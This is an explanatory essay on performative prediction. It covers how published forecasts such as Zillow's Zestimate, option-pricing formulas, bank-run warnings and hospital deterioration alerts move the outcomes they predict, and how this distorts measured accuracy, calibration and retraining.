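# Measuring a model's accuracy when its predictions move the quantity being predicted

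## Predictions that influence their own outcomes

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts, because people see it or because someone acts on it. A familiar example is the Zestimate, a home-value estimate that the American property website Zillow publishes for millions of homes. It comes from an automated valuation model (AVM), software that estimates a property's market value. Suppose a house has a published estimate of $400,000. The owner sees it and lists the house at $405,000, a buyer who has also seen it offers $395,000, and they settle on $400,000. Zillow then compares the estimate with the sale price and finds an error of zero. Zillow can't determine from the sale record whether the model valued the house well or whether the house would have sold for $385,000 if nobody had seen the estimate, and negotiating around it added $15,000.

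A rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, so a good record over many days is evidence of skill. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the contrast between predicting natural and social events to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that changed the thing forecast. House prices fall on the social side of this contrast. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, a study of Zillow's Zestimate, used updates to the algorithm as outside shocks to the published numbers and found that listing and selling outcomes responded significantly.

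### Error, calibration and the missing baseline

Error is the gap between a prediction and an outcome. An estimate of $400,000 for a house that sells at $380,000 is $20,000 too high, or about 5.3% of the sale price. The median absolute percentage error is the middle value when percentage errors are ranked by size, ignoring plus and minus signs. For errors of −1%, 3% and 9%, it is 3%. According to Firks's *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, an estate agent's guide for sellers, Zillow's median error for homes already on the market was 1.78% as of August 8, 2026. This means half of those estimates were within 1.78% of the sale price.

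Yes-or-no events need different measures, because a forecast of 70% can never equal an outcome of 0 or 1. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) defines predictions as calibrated if the event happens in a fraction v of the cases that received probability v. For example, about 10% of all loans with a predicted default risk of 10% should default. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

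All of these measures use the realised outcome, which is what happened after people saw or used the prediction. The baseline outcome is what would have happened if nobody had seen or used it. For the $400,000 house, the realised error is zero and the baseline error is $15,000.

Nobody observes that baseline, because the house sells once, with the estimate on display. The baseline also needs careful definition. Hiding the estimate for one house leaves estimates for neighbouring houses in view, along with sale prices that those estimates may have moved. The Zestimate study also found that Zillow quickly updates its estimates for comparable homes after a listing or a sale. Anyone who wants to measure accuracy without the influence therefore has to choose between the price with one estimate hidden and the price with no estimates anywhere.

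### How a prediction reaches its outcome

Predictions influence outcomes most directly when people anchor on them, meaning that they keep their own judgement close to a figure they have already seen, as the seller and the buyer above did. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), which gives Zillow's estimates as an example, treats the prediction as a partial mediator. A home's features affect its price both directly and through the estimate that the model computes from them. Houses with high estimates do sell for more, but most of them would have done so anyway because they are bigger or better placed, so simply comparing their prices with those of other houses reveals little about the estimate's own effect.

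A prediction can also affect its outcome by influencing a decision, even if the person it concerns never sees it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the larger repayments help cause the default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to change that outcome by spending extra resources on them.

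Some decisions determine whether there is any outcome to observe. A lender that refuses everyone above a certain predicted risk never learns which of them would have repaid. This is usually called the selective labels problem, because outcomes exist only for the cases that the decision let through. The lender sees defaults by borrowers whose risk the model underestimated, but not the model's mistakes about refused applicants who would have repaid. A lender that approves 600 of 1,000 applicants can therefore report a low error rate while knowing nothing about the accuracy of its predictions for the other 400. It may also charge some of the 600 a higher rate, in which case its decisions affect whether borrowers repay as well as which outcomes it can observe.

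Machine-learning researchers often use "performative" to cover changes in a model's inputs as well. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after discovering that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. Such gaming can make a model less accurate even if the student learns nothing from the books, and it is a separate problem from a prediction's influence on the outcome.

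A prediction can move the outcome towards itself, which is a self-fulfilling effect, or away from itself, which is a self-defeating effect. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of two hospital models. One predicts death, and a high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The other predicts readmission, and a high predicted risk prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. The mortality prediction then counts as correct and the readmission prediction as wrong, although the hospital would much prefer the second result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that consumer software has both kinds of effect. A site prominently displays a video that its model predicts people will like, and they watch it, while drivers crowd on to a road that an app showed as clear. How far the measured error shrinks or grows depends on the pass-through,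 the share of a change in the prediction that appears in the realised outcome.

### From bank runs to machine learning

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) named the self-fulfilling case and illustrated it with a fictional bank that was solvent until a rumour of insolvency led its depositors to withdraw their money, causing it to fail. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton argued that a self-fulfilling prophecy brings about a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start.

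Merton's essay was mainly about racial prejudice in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many other jobs, thousands of those workers then took jobs with employers whose workers were on strike. To show that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, Merton pointed to industries where unions had since admitted Black workers and such strikebreaking had almost disappeared. The comparison is rough, since those industries may have differed in other ways, but Merton was right to look for the outcome under a different belief. He mentioned the self-defeating case only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy".

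Merton required the original belief to be false, which is a problem when there was no settled fact to make it false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, replaced that condition with the requirement that the outcome would have been different had the person believed something else. For example, a teacher who expects a pupil to do well may cause the high marks by teaching that pupil better, or may just have noticed the pupil's talent. The pupil gets good marks and the teacher is right in both cases, so Biggs regards them as very hard to tell apart, both for the people involved and for researchers.

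Traders who use a financial model can move prices towards its predictions. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price, and in 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published the theory behind the best-known formula for pricing options. MacKenzie (2003) reports in *An Equation And Its Worlds* that the formula fitted market prices only approximately at first, and that prices on the new Chicago options exchange initially strayed further from it than prices in the older New York market. By the second half of the 1970s, the discrepancies in Chicago had become economically insignificant, partly because traders were using the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, and they sold options that looked expensive against the sheets and bought ones that looked cheap, which pushed prices towards the theory. The fit deteriorated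 again after the stock-market crash of October 1987.

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, calls movement towards a model "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, and movement away from it "counterperformativity". Unlike a prophecy, a model built into software and procedures can have these effects even when its users doubt it or do not know it exists. MacKenzie cautions that a closer fit after traders adopt a model is consistent with influence but does not prove it, because prices may have moved for other reasons. Influence also has limits. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled the price of every option, traders who relied on the formula would have lost money and dropped it. A model can therefore be partly right and partly self-fulfilling, in proportions that are open to dispute. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*,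 gives the formula a smaller role, arguing that it refined valuation and hedging methods that option traders already used. To the extent that Mixon is right, the formula described existing practice, and less of the later fit is due to its influence.

By 1954, economists had proved that under mild conditions at least one public forecast, called a fixed point, stays correct after people react to it. In machine learning, the subject is known as "performative prediction", a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). The adjective comes from the philosophical term "performative utterance", which refers to a sentence such as "I apologize" that carries out an act instead of describing one. Standard machine-learning theory assumes that a model does not affect the data it is used on. *Performative Prediction* drops this assumption and uses D(θ) for the distribution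 of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ.

### What an accuracy figure can answer

People use accuracy figures to answer at least three questions: whether a prediction matched the outcome, whether it would have matched if nobody had seen or used it, and whether using it did good. The prediction for the $400,000 house matched the outcome exactly, but would have been off by $15,000 if nobody had seen or used it. Neither fact shows whether using it did good. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes*, a release from a professional society for operations research, reports that the Zestimate raises buyers' surplus (what the home is worth to them beyond the price) by 5.94% on average and sellers' profit by 4.36%. The release attributes the gains to reduced uncertainty, even where an estimate is too high or too low. An inaccurate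 estimate may therefore help people, while the mortality model may be accurate and still do harm.

The usual way to test a predictive model is to fit it on some past records and compare its predictions with the outcomes in the rest. For rain, this one test is enough to answer all three questions. The forecast does not affect whether it rains, so match and knowledge coincide. The benefit can be calculated from the same records once someone decides how bad it is to get wet and how bad it is to carry an umbrella unnecessarily. Because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, we can work out how a person who followed the forecast would have fared on each past day. When the prediction does influence the outcome, the records contain only what happened under the action someone took, not what would have happened under any other.

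Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the problem exact. Let θ be a new model and φ whatever was in place when the records were collected, and let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of the new model on those records. The loss that the new model will show once it is in use is then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation is true by simple algebra, but it separates two ways a model can score well. The model can have a low loss under existing conditions, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or its deployment can shift the data to where its loss is lower, which they call steering. If no one has published estimates before, the example house contributes $15,000 to the learning term and −$15,000 to the steering term in brackets, for a total of zero. For rain forecasts, the bracket is always zero. A held-out test estimates the learning term alone, so it gives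 the loss in use only when the steering term is zero.

Even the learning term measures a model's knowledge only if earlier predictions did not influence the old records. After a website has displayed estimates for years, the sale prices in those records partly reflect the estimates. Suppose an old estimate of $400,000 raised a house's sale price from $385,000 to $400,000. In the held-out test, a new model that values the house at $385,000 will show a $15,000 error, while a model that repeats the old model's mistake will show none.

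## How influence shrinks or inflates measured error

Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 if nobody saw an estimate of its value, and a website displays an estimate of $440,000. Let v be the baseline value, z the displayed estimate and p the price at which the house sells. If the estimate pulls the price a fraction α of the way from v to z, then

p = (1 − α)v + αz.

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, build a model of the Zestimate on this equation, with α as the weight that buyers and sellers give to the estimate over their own judgement. Subtracting z from both sides gives

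p − z = (1 − α)(v − z).

The left side is the realised error and v − z is the baseline error, so influence multiplies the baseline error by 1 − α. At α = 0.15, roughly the average that Malik and Manzoor estimate for the Zestimate, the house sells for $406,000 and the estimate appears to be $34,000 too high, although its baseline error is $40,000. The table gives results for other values of α and includes a rival model's $410,000 estimate, which nobody saw.

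| Pass-through α | Sale price | Measured error of the displayed $440,000 estimate | Measured error of the unseen $410,000 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $380,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 0 | $400,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.15 | $406,000 | $34,000 | $4,000 |
| 0.7 | $428,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| 1 | $440,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

At α = 0.7, the displayed estimate has a measured error of $12,000, or 2.8% of the sale price, compared with a baseline error of 10%. At α = 1, any estimate has a measured error of zero, however far it is from the baseline value.

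A negative α means that the estimate is self-defeating, because it moves the price away from the estimated value. An owner who trusts the $440,000 figure might list the house too high, watch it sit unsold for months and finally accept $380,000. The measured error is then 1.5 times the baseline error. α can also be greater than 1, in which case the price overshoots the estimate. If α is greater than 2, the measured error is again larger than the baseline error.

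### Noise in the sale price

Sale prices also depend on accidents, such as who happened to be house-hunting that week. Add a noise term ε that averages zero and has nothing to do with the estimate's error, and let v be the average price the house would fetch if nobody saw the estimate. Then

p − z = (1 − α)(v − z) + ε.

One sale now says very little. At α = 0.7, a lucky $12,000 brings the price up to $440,000 and the measured error down to zero, while an unlucky $12,000 doubles the measured error to $24,000. Averaging over many houses does not remove the noise, because squaring the errors (or ignoring their signs) stops the lucky and unlucky sales from cancelling out. The mean squared error is

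(1 − α)² × (mean squared baseline error) + (variance of the noise).

When pass-through is small, the noise can raise measured error more than influence lowers it. Suppose a model's baseline errors have a root mean square (the square root of the average squared error) of $40,000. At α = 0.15, influence reduces this to $34,000, but noise with a standard deviation above about $21,000 raises the measured figure above $40,000. A published error rate can therefore overstate a model's baseline error even when people follow its estimates.

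If the noise is the same size whatever people see, the measured error at full reliance (α = 1) equals the noise. In Malik and Manzoor's model, however, the noise comes from disagreement among buyers and sellers, who disagree less when they rely on the same estimate. The noise is then also multiplied by 1 − α, so measured error falls to zero at full reliance.

### Comparisons with a model nobody saw

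The unseen rival in the table has a baseline error of $10,000, a quarter of the displayed estimate's. At α = 0.7, though, it misses the $428,000 sale price by $18,000 while the displayed estimate misses by only $12,000, so a company that kept the model with the lower measured error would keep the worse one. At α = 0.15, the rival still has the lower measured error, and that error is smaller than its baseline error because the sale price has moved towards both estimates.

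Even an unseen rival estimate that exactly matches the $400,000 baseline misses the $428,000 sale by $28,000. Without noise, such a rival always misses by α times the displayed estimate's baseline error, while the displayed estimate misses by 1 − α times that error. The displayed estimate therefore has the smaller error when α is above 0.5.

Over many houses the bias depends on how the two models' mistakes are related. Let D be the displayed model's root-mean-square baseline error and R the rival's. If the mistakes are unrelated, the displayed model's mean squared error against sale prices is (1 − α)²D² and the rival's is R² + α²D², with the same noise added to both. The rival comes out ahead only if

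R² < (1 − 2α)D².

At α = 0.15 this requires R to be less than about 84% of D, so a rival that is 10% more accurate would lose. At α = −0.5 the bias favours the rival, which wins even with baseline errors 40% larger. Two valuation models that use similar data will usually share some mistakes. When α is positive, sale prices have moved in the direction of those mistakes, which helps the rival, so the test favours models that resemble the one on display.

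### Retraining on influenced prices

Companies periodically retrain valuation models on these influenced prices. In Malik and Manzoor's model, the algorithm sorts homes into groups with similar features and values each home at its group's average price in the previous period. Suppose every home in a group is worth $400,000 and the algorithm first estimates $440,000. With no influence, one retraining corrects the mistake. At α = 0.7, the homes sell for $428,000, which becomes the next estimate, and the following two estimates are $419,600 and $413,720. At α = 1, the estimate stays at $440,000 indefinitely.

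Each retraining therefore leaves a fraction α of any error that comparable homes share. If the values of those homes also drift together by a random amount each period, the remaining old errors add to the new ones. Ignoring noise, the variance of the shared error settles at 1/(1 − α²) times what it would be without influence, which is almost double at α = 0.7.

Malik and Manzoor concentrate on what happens to the algorithm's reported confidence. They define true error as Var[v − z], the variance of the gap between value and estimate, and measured error as Var[p − z], the variance of the gap between sale price and estimate. Zillow can calculate only the second. Writing σ² for the variance of people's own valuations and δ for the share of that disagreement which survives bargaining (one sixth in the simpler version of the model), they obtain

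Var[p − z] = (1 − α)²(Var[v − z] + δσ²).

With nobody relying on the estimate, measured error is slightly larger than true error because of the noise. As reliance grows, measured error falls below it. People then decide how much to rely on the estimate by comparing its published error with their own:

α = σ² / (σ² + Var[p − z]).

A lower published error makes people rely more on the algorithm, which lowers the next published error. In Malik and Manzoor's example, homes cost about $1 million, people's own valuations have a typical error of $10,000, and the algorithm has a measured error of $20,000 before anyone sees its predictions. Reliance starts at 0.2, which multiplies the measured variance by 0.64. The lower error raises reliance to 0.28, and the cycle repeats until reliance levels off at 0.5. The measured error is then $10,000, but the true error is still nearly twice that.

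In this example, the measured error before launch is exactly twice people's own error. Whenever it is lower than that, reliance climbs to 1. Starting from $14,100, for instance, reliance rises to 0.33, 0.53, 0.69, 0.84 and 0.95 over five rounds. By then the measured error is below $700, although the true error, on the model's assumptions, is still about $13,500. At α = 1 every house sells for its estimate and the published error is zero, so nobody has a reason to rely on the estimate any less. Better algorithms are more likely to reach this point because they start with lower errors.

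In this example, sale prices move further from the homes' true values as the published error falls. Before the launch, bargained prices were off by about $4,100. At full reliance on the algorithm, they are off by its whole error of $13,500. Sellers may still gain. In Malik and Manzoor's model, a shared estimate spares them the cost of working out a price, so risk-neutral sellers do better, but risk-averse sellers can end up worse off because the price is more uncertain.

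Malik and Manzoor also state that true error rises with reliance, but their derivation does not support this. They divide true error into drift in values since the last training, features that the algorithm cannot price, and sampling noise from averaging a limited number of sales. Reliance multiplies the sampling noise by (1 − α)², which equals 1 − α(2 − α), so the noise should fall as reliance rises. The next line of the derivation adds the α(2 − α) term where it should subtract it. A factor that they drop for simplicity does push true error up, but both effects are small when each estimate averages many sales. Correcting the sign does not change the formula for measured error or the equilibrium at full reliance.

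True error can still rise for a different reason. The derivation assumes that the errors of different homes are independent, so they mostly average out within a group. But homes in the same group receive the same estimate and share its error. This shared error is the carry-over described above, and at full reliance it grows without limit. Values keep drifting while the estimates never follow them, so sale prices gradually lose their connection to what people would otherwise have paid.

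The housing market is probably not very close to this. Malik and Manzoor cite surveys that put the error in people's own valuations at 5.3% to 16%, and they find an average Zestimate error of 4.36% in the spring of 2021. Taken at face value, their rule gives a reliance of 0.6 to 0.9 for those figures, at least four times the 0.15 they estimate from sales. They allow for this gap with an extra factor for trust and adoption, which weakens the loop and can stop it short of full reliance. They also expect the market to counteract the loop, because owners in an overpriced neighbourhood will eventually fail to sell at the estimate and stop believing it.

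Malik and Manzoor's evidence for overconfidence is weak. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average width of the range it displays around each estimate grew from 22.69% to 24.66%, even though the average error fell to 3.41%. They suggest that the old ranges were too narrow and Zillow fixed them, but they acknowledge that this does not confirm their model. Zillow may simply have changed how it calculates the range.

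### Warnings that prevent the event

Hospital warnings that a patient may deteriorate or die can be self-defeating, like the readmission predictions mentioned earlier. For example, a model might flag 300 of 1,000 patients, including 90 of the 100 who would die under usual care. If doctors didn't act on the warnings, the model's sensitivity, the share of deaths it flags, would be 90%, and 30% of its warnings would be correct. If doctors act on the warnings and save 45 of those 90 patients, the hospital records 55 deaths, 45 of them among flagged patients. Measured sensitivity then falls to 82% and only 15% of the warnings appear correct, even though the model flagged the same patients.

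Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, ran a simulation based on a published model for hospital records. They gave some flagged patients an extra treatment that prevented some of the bad outcomes, then scored the unchanged model against the altered records. Its measured performance fell substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective. In a further simulation, a rise of 0.16 in the probability of treatment produced a relative bias of about 40% in sensitivity and 65% in the share of correct warnings. The share of unflagged patients who stay well is unaffected, as long as the model changes care only through its warnings. A hospital that takes the other figures at face value might retrain or scrap a model because its warnings led to effective treatment. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) call a model's influence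 on care a major source of bias in judging its standalone performance, and note that researchers do not agree on which measures a hospital should monitor.

Retraining on such records can damage the model. If the model raises an alarm about a patient with dangerous signs and treatment works, the record pairs those signs with survival. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They trained a model to predict deaths, changed some of the outcomes in later records as if doctors had acted on its warnings, and retrained it on the result. After each update, they set the alarm threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths, then measured specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raised no alarm.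 The model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

These are relative losses. The preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives the underlying values for the mildest case, in which only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, so alarms went off for 73% of survivors instead of 56%. The AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly stabilised after another retraining or two.

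The harm is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, which may not fully explain it. The simulation also turned 1% of the model's correct all-clears into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model rated them as safe. Survivors greatly outnumber deaths, so 1% of the all-clears can be as many patients as 5% of the correct warnings. The neglected patients also looked healthy, so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must lower its threshold a long way to include them. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining harms a model even without neglect, but the headline figures combine the effects of prevented deaths and neglect.

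One model's effect on patients can also make another model perform worse. In a second scenario, Vaid and colleagues assumed that a hospital already used a model to prevent acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that sometimes leads to death. A new model for predicting deaths, trained on that hospital's records, had 8% to 15% lower specificity than it would otherwise have had. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury, and in the scenario the earlier model prevented between 18 and 185 of those 404, depending on how well its warnings worked. Leaving treated patients out of the training data, or marking them for the model, did not fully restore performance. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, compares predictive models to other medical tools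 that need regular maintenance, rather than calling them unreliable.

Evidence from a working hospital model suggests smaller effects. CHARTwatch has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) used staff surveys and patient charts to estimate how often 100 consecutive alerts prevented harm, then simulated retraining over a range of rates based on the results. The simulated rate closest to what they observed was 10%. The resulting bias changed the AUROC by less than 2% at each retraining, although the changes added up over time. Vaid and colleagues had found a drop of almost 10% with a rate of 5%. The two results are not directly comparable because the hospitals and patients differ, but the gap suggests that the larger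 losses depend heavily on how the simulation was set up. Clinicians also disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts, which limits how much any model can change its own records.

Influence can also run in one direction in the data used to test a model and in the opposite direction where the model is later used. The $440,000 estimate would have a measured error of $12,000 in a trial city where α is 0.7, and $60,000 in a country where α is −0.5. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this combination is the worst case for anyone who generalises from a sample, and proves upper limits on the resulting error. The paper applies these limits to German job seekers, whom an employment agency sends on training courses if a model predicts long-term unemployment. The more people the agency sends because of the predictions, the weaker the guarantee on the model's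 error for job seekers outside the sample. The paper also shows how retraining on influenced data can strengthen this guarantee.

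## Why a forecast can be calibrated and still uninformative

Suppose an agency publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run in the coming year. A higher figure frightens more depositors into withdrawing their money. Let q be the published probability and f(q) the true probability of a run once q is public, with

f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

Suppose an agency announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and the announcement makes the actual probability 0.1 + 0.8p. If the agency announces zero, the chance of a run is 10%. If it announces 10%, the chance rises to 18%, and if it then announces 18%, the chance rises to 24.4%. The only announcement that stays correct is 50%, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the agency announces 50% for 100 such banks, about 50 will suffer runs, so its forecasts are calibrated. If it had announced zero for all of them, about 10 would have suffered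 runs.

Depositors learn very little from the 50% forecast. It is the same for every bank, so it doesn't help them work out which half will have runs. It also doesn't show them that all 100 banks were fairly safe before the agency published anything.

The equation has the same form as the one for house prices, with 0.5 in place of the baseline value v. For houses, the estimate that stays correct is the baseline value, because buyers who see no estimate rely on their own judgement of the house. The bank is different because depositors who see no warning probably leave their money where it is, as if the agency had announced zero. The baseline probability of a run is then 10%, and the calibrated forecast of 50% is five times the baseline.

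Calibrated forecasts can differ between banks and still mislead about baseline risk. If a bank's chance of a run is b when the announced forecast is zero, and the pass-through is α, its calibrated forecast is b/(1 − α). When α is 0.8 at every bank, the forecasts rank the banks correctly but overstate each baseline risk fivefold. When α differs between banks, the ranking can be wrong too. A bank with a baseline risk of 10% and a pass-through of 0.8 has a calibrated forecast of 50%, while a bank with a baseline risk of 20% but less nervous depositors, and so a pass-through of 0.5, has a calibrated forecast of only 40%.

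### Several calibrated forecasts for the same bank

Depositors might ignore mild warnings and panic at severe ones, which gives an S-shaped response. The table compares the straight-line response above with one such curve, f(q) = 0.072 + 0.056q + 2.4q² − 1.6q³.

| Announced probability | Chance of a run, straight line | Chance of a run, S-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
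| 30% | 34% | 26.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 92.8% |

With the S-shaped response, the agency can announce 10%, 50% or 90% and be perfectly calibrated each time. Out of 100 banks, about 10, 50 or 90 would then have runs. The 10% and 90% forecasts are equally calibrated and have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so neither measure gives the agency a reason to prefer 10 runs to 90. The agency has to choose by comparing how much damage each announcement would do, which accuracy doesn't measure.

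### When a correct public forecast exists

If an outcome has upper and lower limits and responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will be correct after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani proved this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Herbert Simon proved it the same year in a paper on election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or loser (an underdog effect). Morgenstern had thought that people's reactions made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible, but these proofs show that this does not follow.

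For a single probability q, at least one announcement is correct if f has no jumps. The gap f(q) − q between the true chance and the announcement can't be negative at q = 0 or positive at q = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so it must equal zero somewhere in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many forecasts published together. The argument also covers self-defeating forecasts. If warnings made runs less likely, with f(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q, an announcement of 50% would still be correct.

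The proof fails if the response has a jump. Suppose the government guarantees deposits at any bank with a published risk of 40% or more, which cuts the chance of a run to 5%. Below 40%, depositors react as before, and the true chance is always higher than the announcement (39% leads to 41.2%). From 40% upwards, the true chance is 5%, so no announcement is correct. Such thresholds are common. Perdomo describes school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off.

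Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied public predictions in a model of an economy where people trade under uncertainty. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Stable and optimal models

A proof that a correct forecast exists doesn't show how to find it. To calculate it directly, the agency would need to know how depositors would react to announcements it has never made. In practice, it would probably publish a figure, count the runs and revise. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation, in which each new model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. For the bank with the straight-line response, the agency would announce the last observed rate of runs each time. Starting from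 zero, the announcements are 10%, 18%, 24.4% and so on, and the distance to 50% shrinks by a fifth with each revision. After ten revisions, the announcement is about 45%. Each revision looks like a sensible response to new evidence, although the agency's own forecasts caused most of the additional runs.

A model θ is performatively stable if no other available model θ′ has a lower loss, Risk(θ′, D(θ)), on the data D(θ) that θ produces. Retraining on that data then returns the same model. A model's performative risk is its loss on the data it produces, Risk(θ, D(θ)), and a performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. To judge stability, we compare all models on the same data, but to judge optimality, we compare each model on the data that would result from using it.

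Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins that respond to predictions. Suppose that when the prediction is 50%, coins of type A land heads 65% of the time and coins of type B land heads 35% of the time. Moving the prediction by one percentage point moves the chance of heads by a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable model predicts 70% for type A and 30% for type B, and the coins land heads at exactly those rates. The optimal model predicts 80% and 20%, but the coins land heads 72.5% and 27.5% of the time. The optimal model is miscalibrated, yet its Brier score of 0.205 is better than the stable model's 0.210, because its exaggerated predictions make the coins more lopsided and so easier to predict. The gap is much wider for the bank with the straight-line response, where the calibrated 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and an announcement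 of zero or 100% has an expected score of 0.10.

A stable model fits the present data at least as well as any other model the company has, but the outcomes may still be nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss. No other model would have a lower error in use than an optimal model, but the low error may come from pushing outcomes towards the predictions. Neither property implies that the predictions would have been right if nobody had used them. In the coin example, the optimal model's 80% is further from the original 65% than the stable model's 70%.

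Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a company can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it on its own data, but to confirm that it is optimal, the company would have to know how every alternative would perform if deployed. Both definitions also assume that people react to a model as if it were the first one they had seen, but depositors who remember last year's false alarm might react differently.

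### When retraining settles down

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the furthest the distribution of outcomes can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement, counted as probability times distance, needed to turn one distribution into the other. The loss function has minimum curvature γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, meaning that a change in the forecast must move the true probability by less than the forecast changed.

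The straight-line response satisfies this condition because ε is 0.8, so each revision reduces the remaining distance to 80% of what it was. The S-shaped response does not, because its slope reaches about 1.26. An agency that starts at 45% will drift down towards 10%, and one that starts at 55% will drift up towards 90%. Retraining never leads the agency to the calibrated 50% unless it starts there. Retraining can also fail to settle on any forecast. If f(q) = 1 − q, an agency that announces 20% will see runs at 80% of banks, then announce 80% and see runs at 20%. It will keep alternating between the two forecasts, although 50% would have been correct.

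Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also prove that under similar conditions the stable and optimal models are close together. However, their bound on the distance grows with ε, so it is useful only when influence is weak. For the bank with the straight-line response, the bound is 0.8, but no possible announcement is more than 0.5 from the stable one.

### Finding a calibrated forecast without continuity

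Perdomo proves that forecasters who may choose between predictions at random can always find approximately calibrated ones efficiently, even when the response has jumps. For the bank with the 40% guarantee, the agency could announce 39.99% about 95% of the time and 40% otherwise. Runs would follow about 42% of the lower announcements and 5% of the higher ones, for an overall rate of 40%. The agency is calibrated if 39.99% and 40% count as the same forecast, but both forecasts are wrong when checked separately. Perdomo's guarantee covers only checks that vary continuously with the prediction, and such checks can't distinguish two almost identical predictions.

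The method comes from online forecasting, where an algorithm makes a series of predictions and an opponent sees each one before choosing the outcome. In one version, the algorithm adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and predictions. If outcomes have been higher than predicted even near a prediction of 1, it predicts 1, and if they have been no higher than predicted near 0, it predicts 0. Otherwise, it searches for a prediction at which the weighted errors cancel. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps all n prediction rules and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining miscalibration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The forecaster does not need to know f, but the response must stay the same over time, and a prediction about one case must not affect another. Bank runs often violate the second condition because panic spreads.

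Calibrated forecasts can still be very poor. In Perdomo's example, the true probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. The calibrated solution mixes forecasts of 50% and very slightly more. Its mean squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, and it explains none of the variation in outcomes. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an error of just 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. A lower error isn't necessarily better for the people involved, though, because the forecaster reaches 0.01 by making the event almost impossible or almost certain, whether it is a graduation or a bank run.

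### Calibration within groups and across decisions

A forecast can be calibrated overall and still be too high for small banks and too low for large ones. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups. Perdomo's method can achieve this as well, because each prediction only has to match the outcome that follows it.

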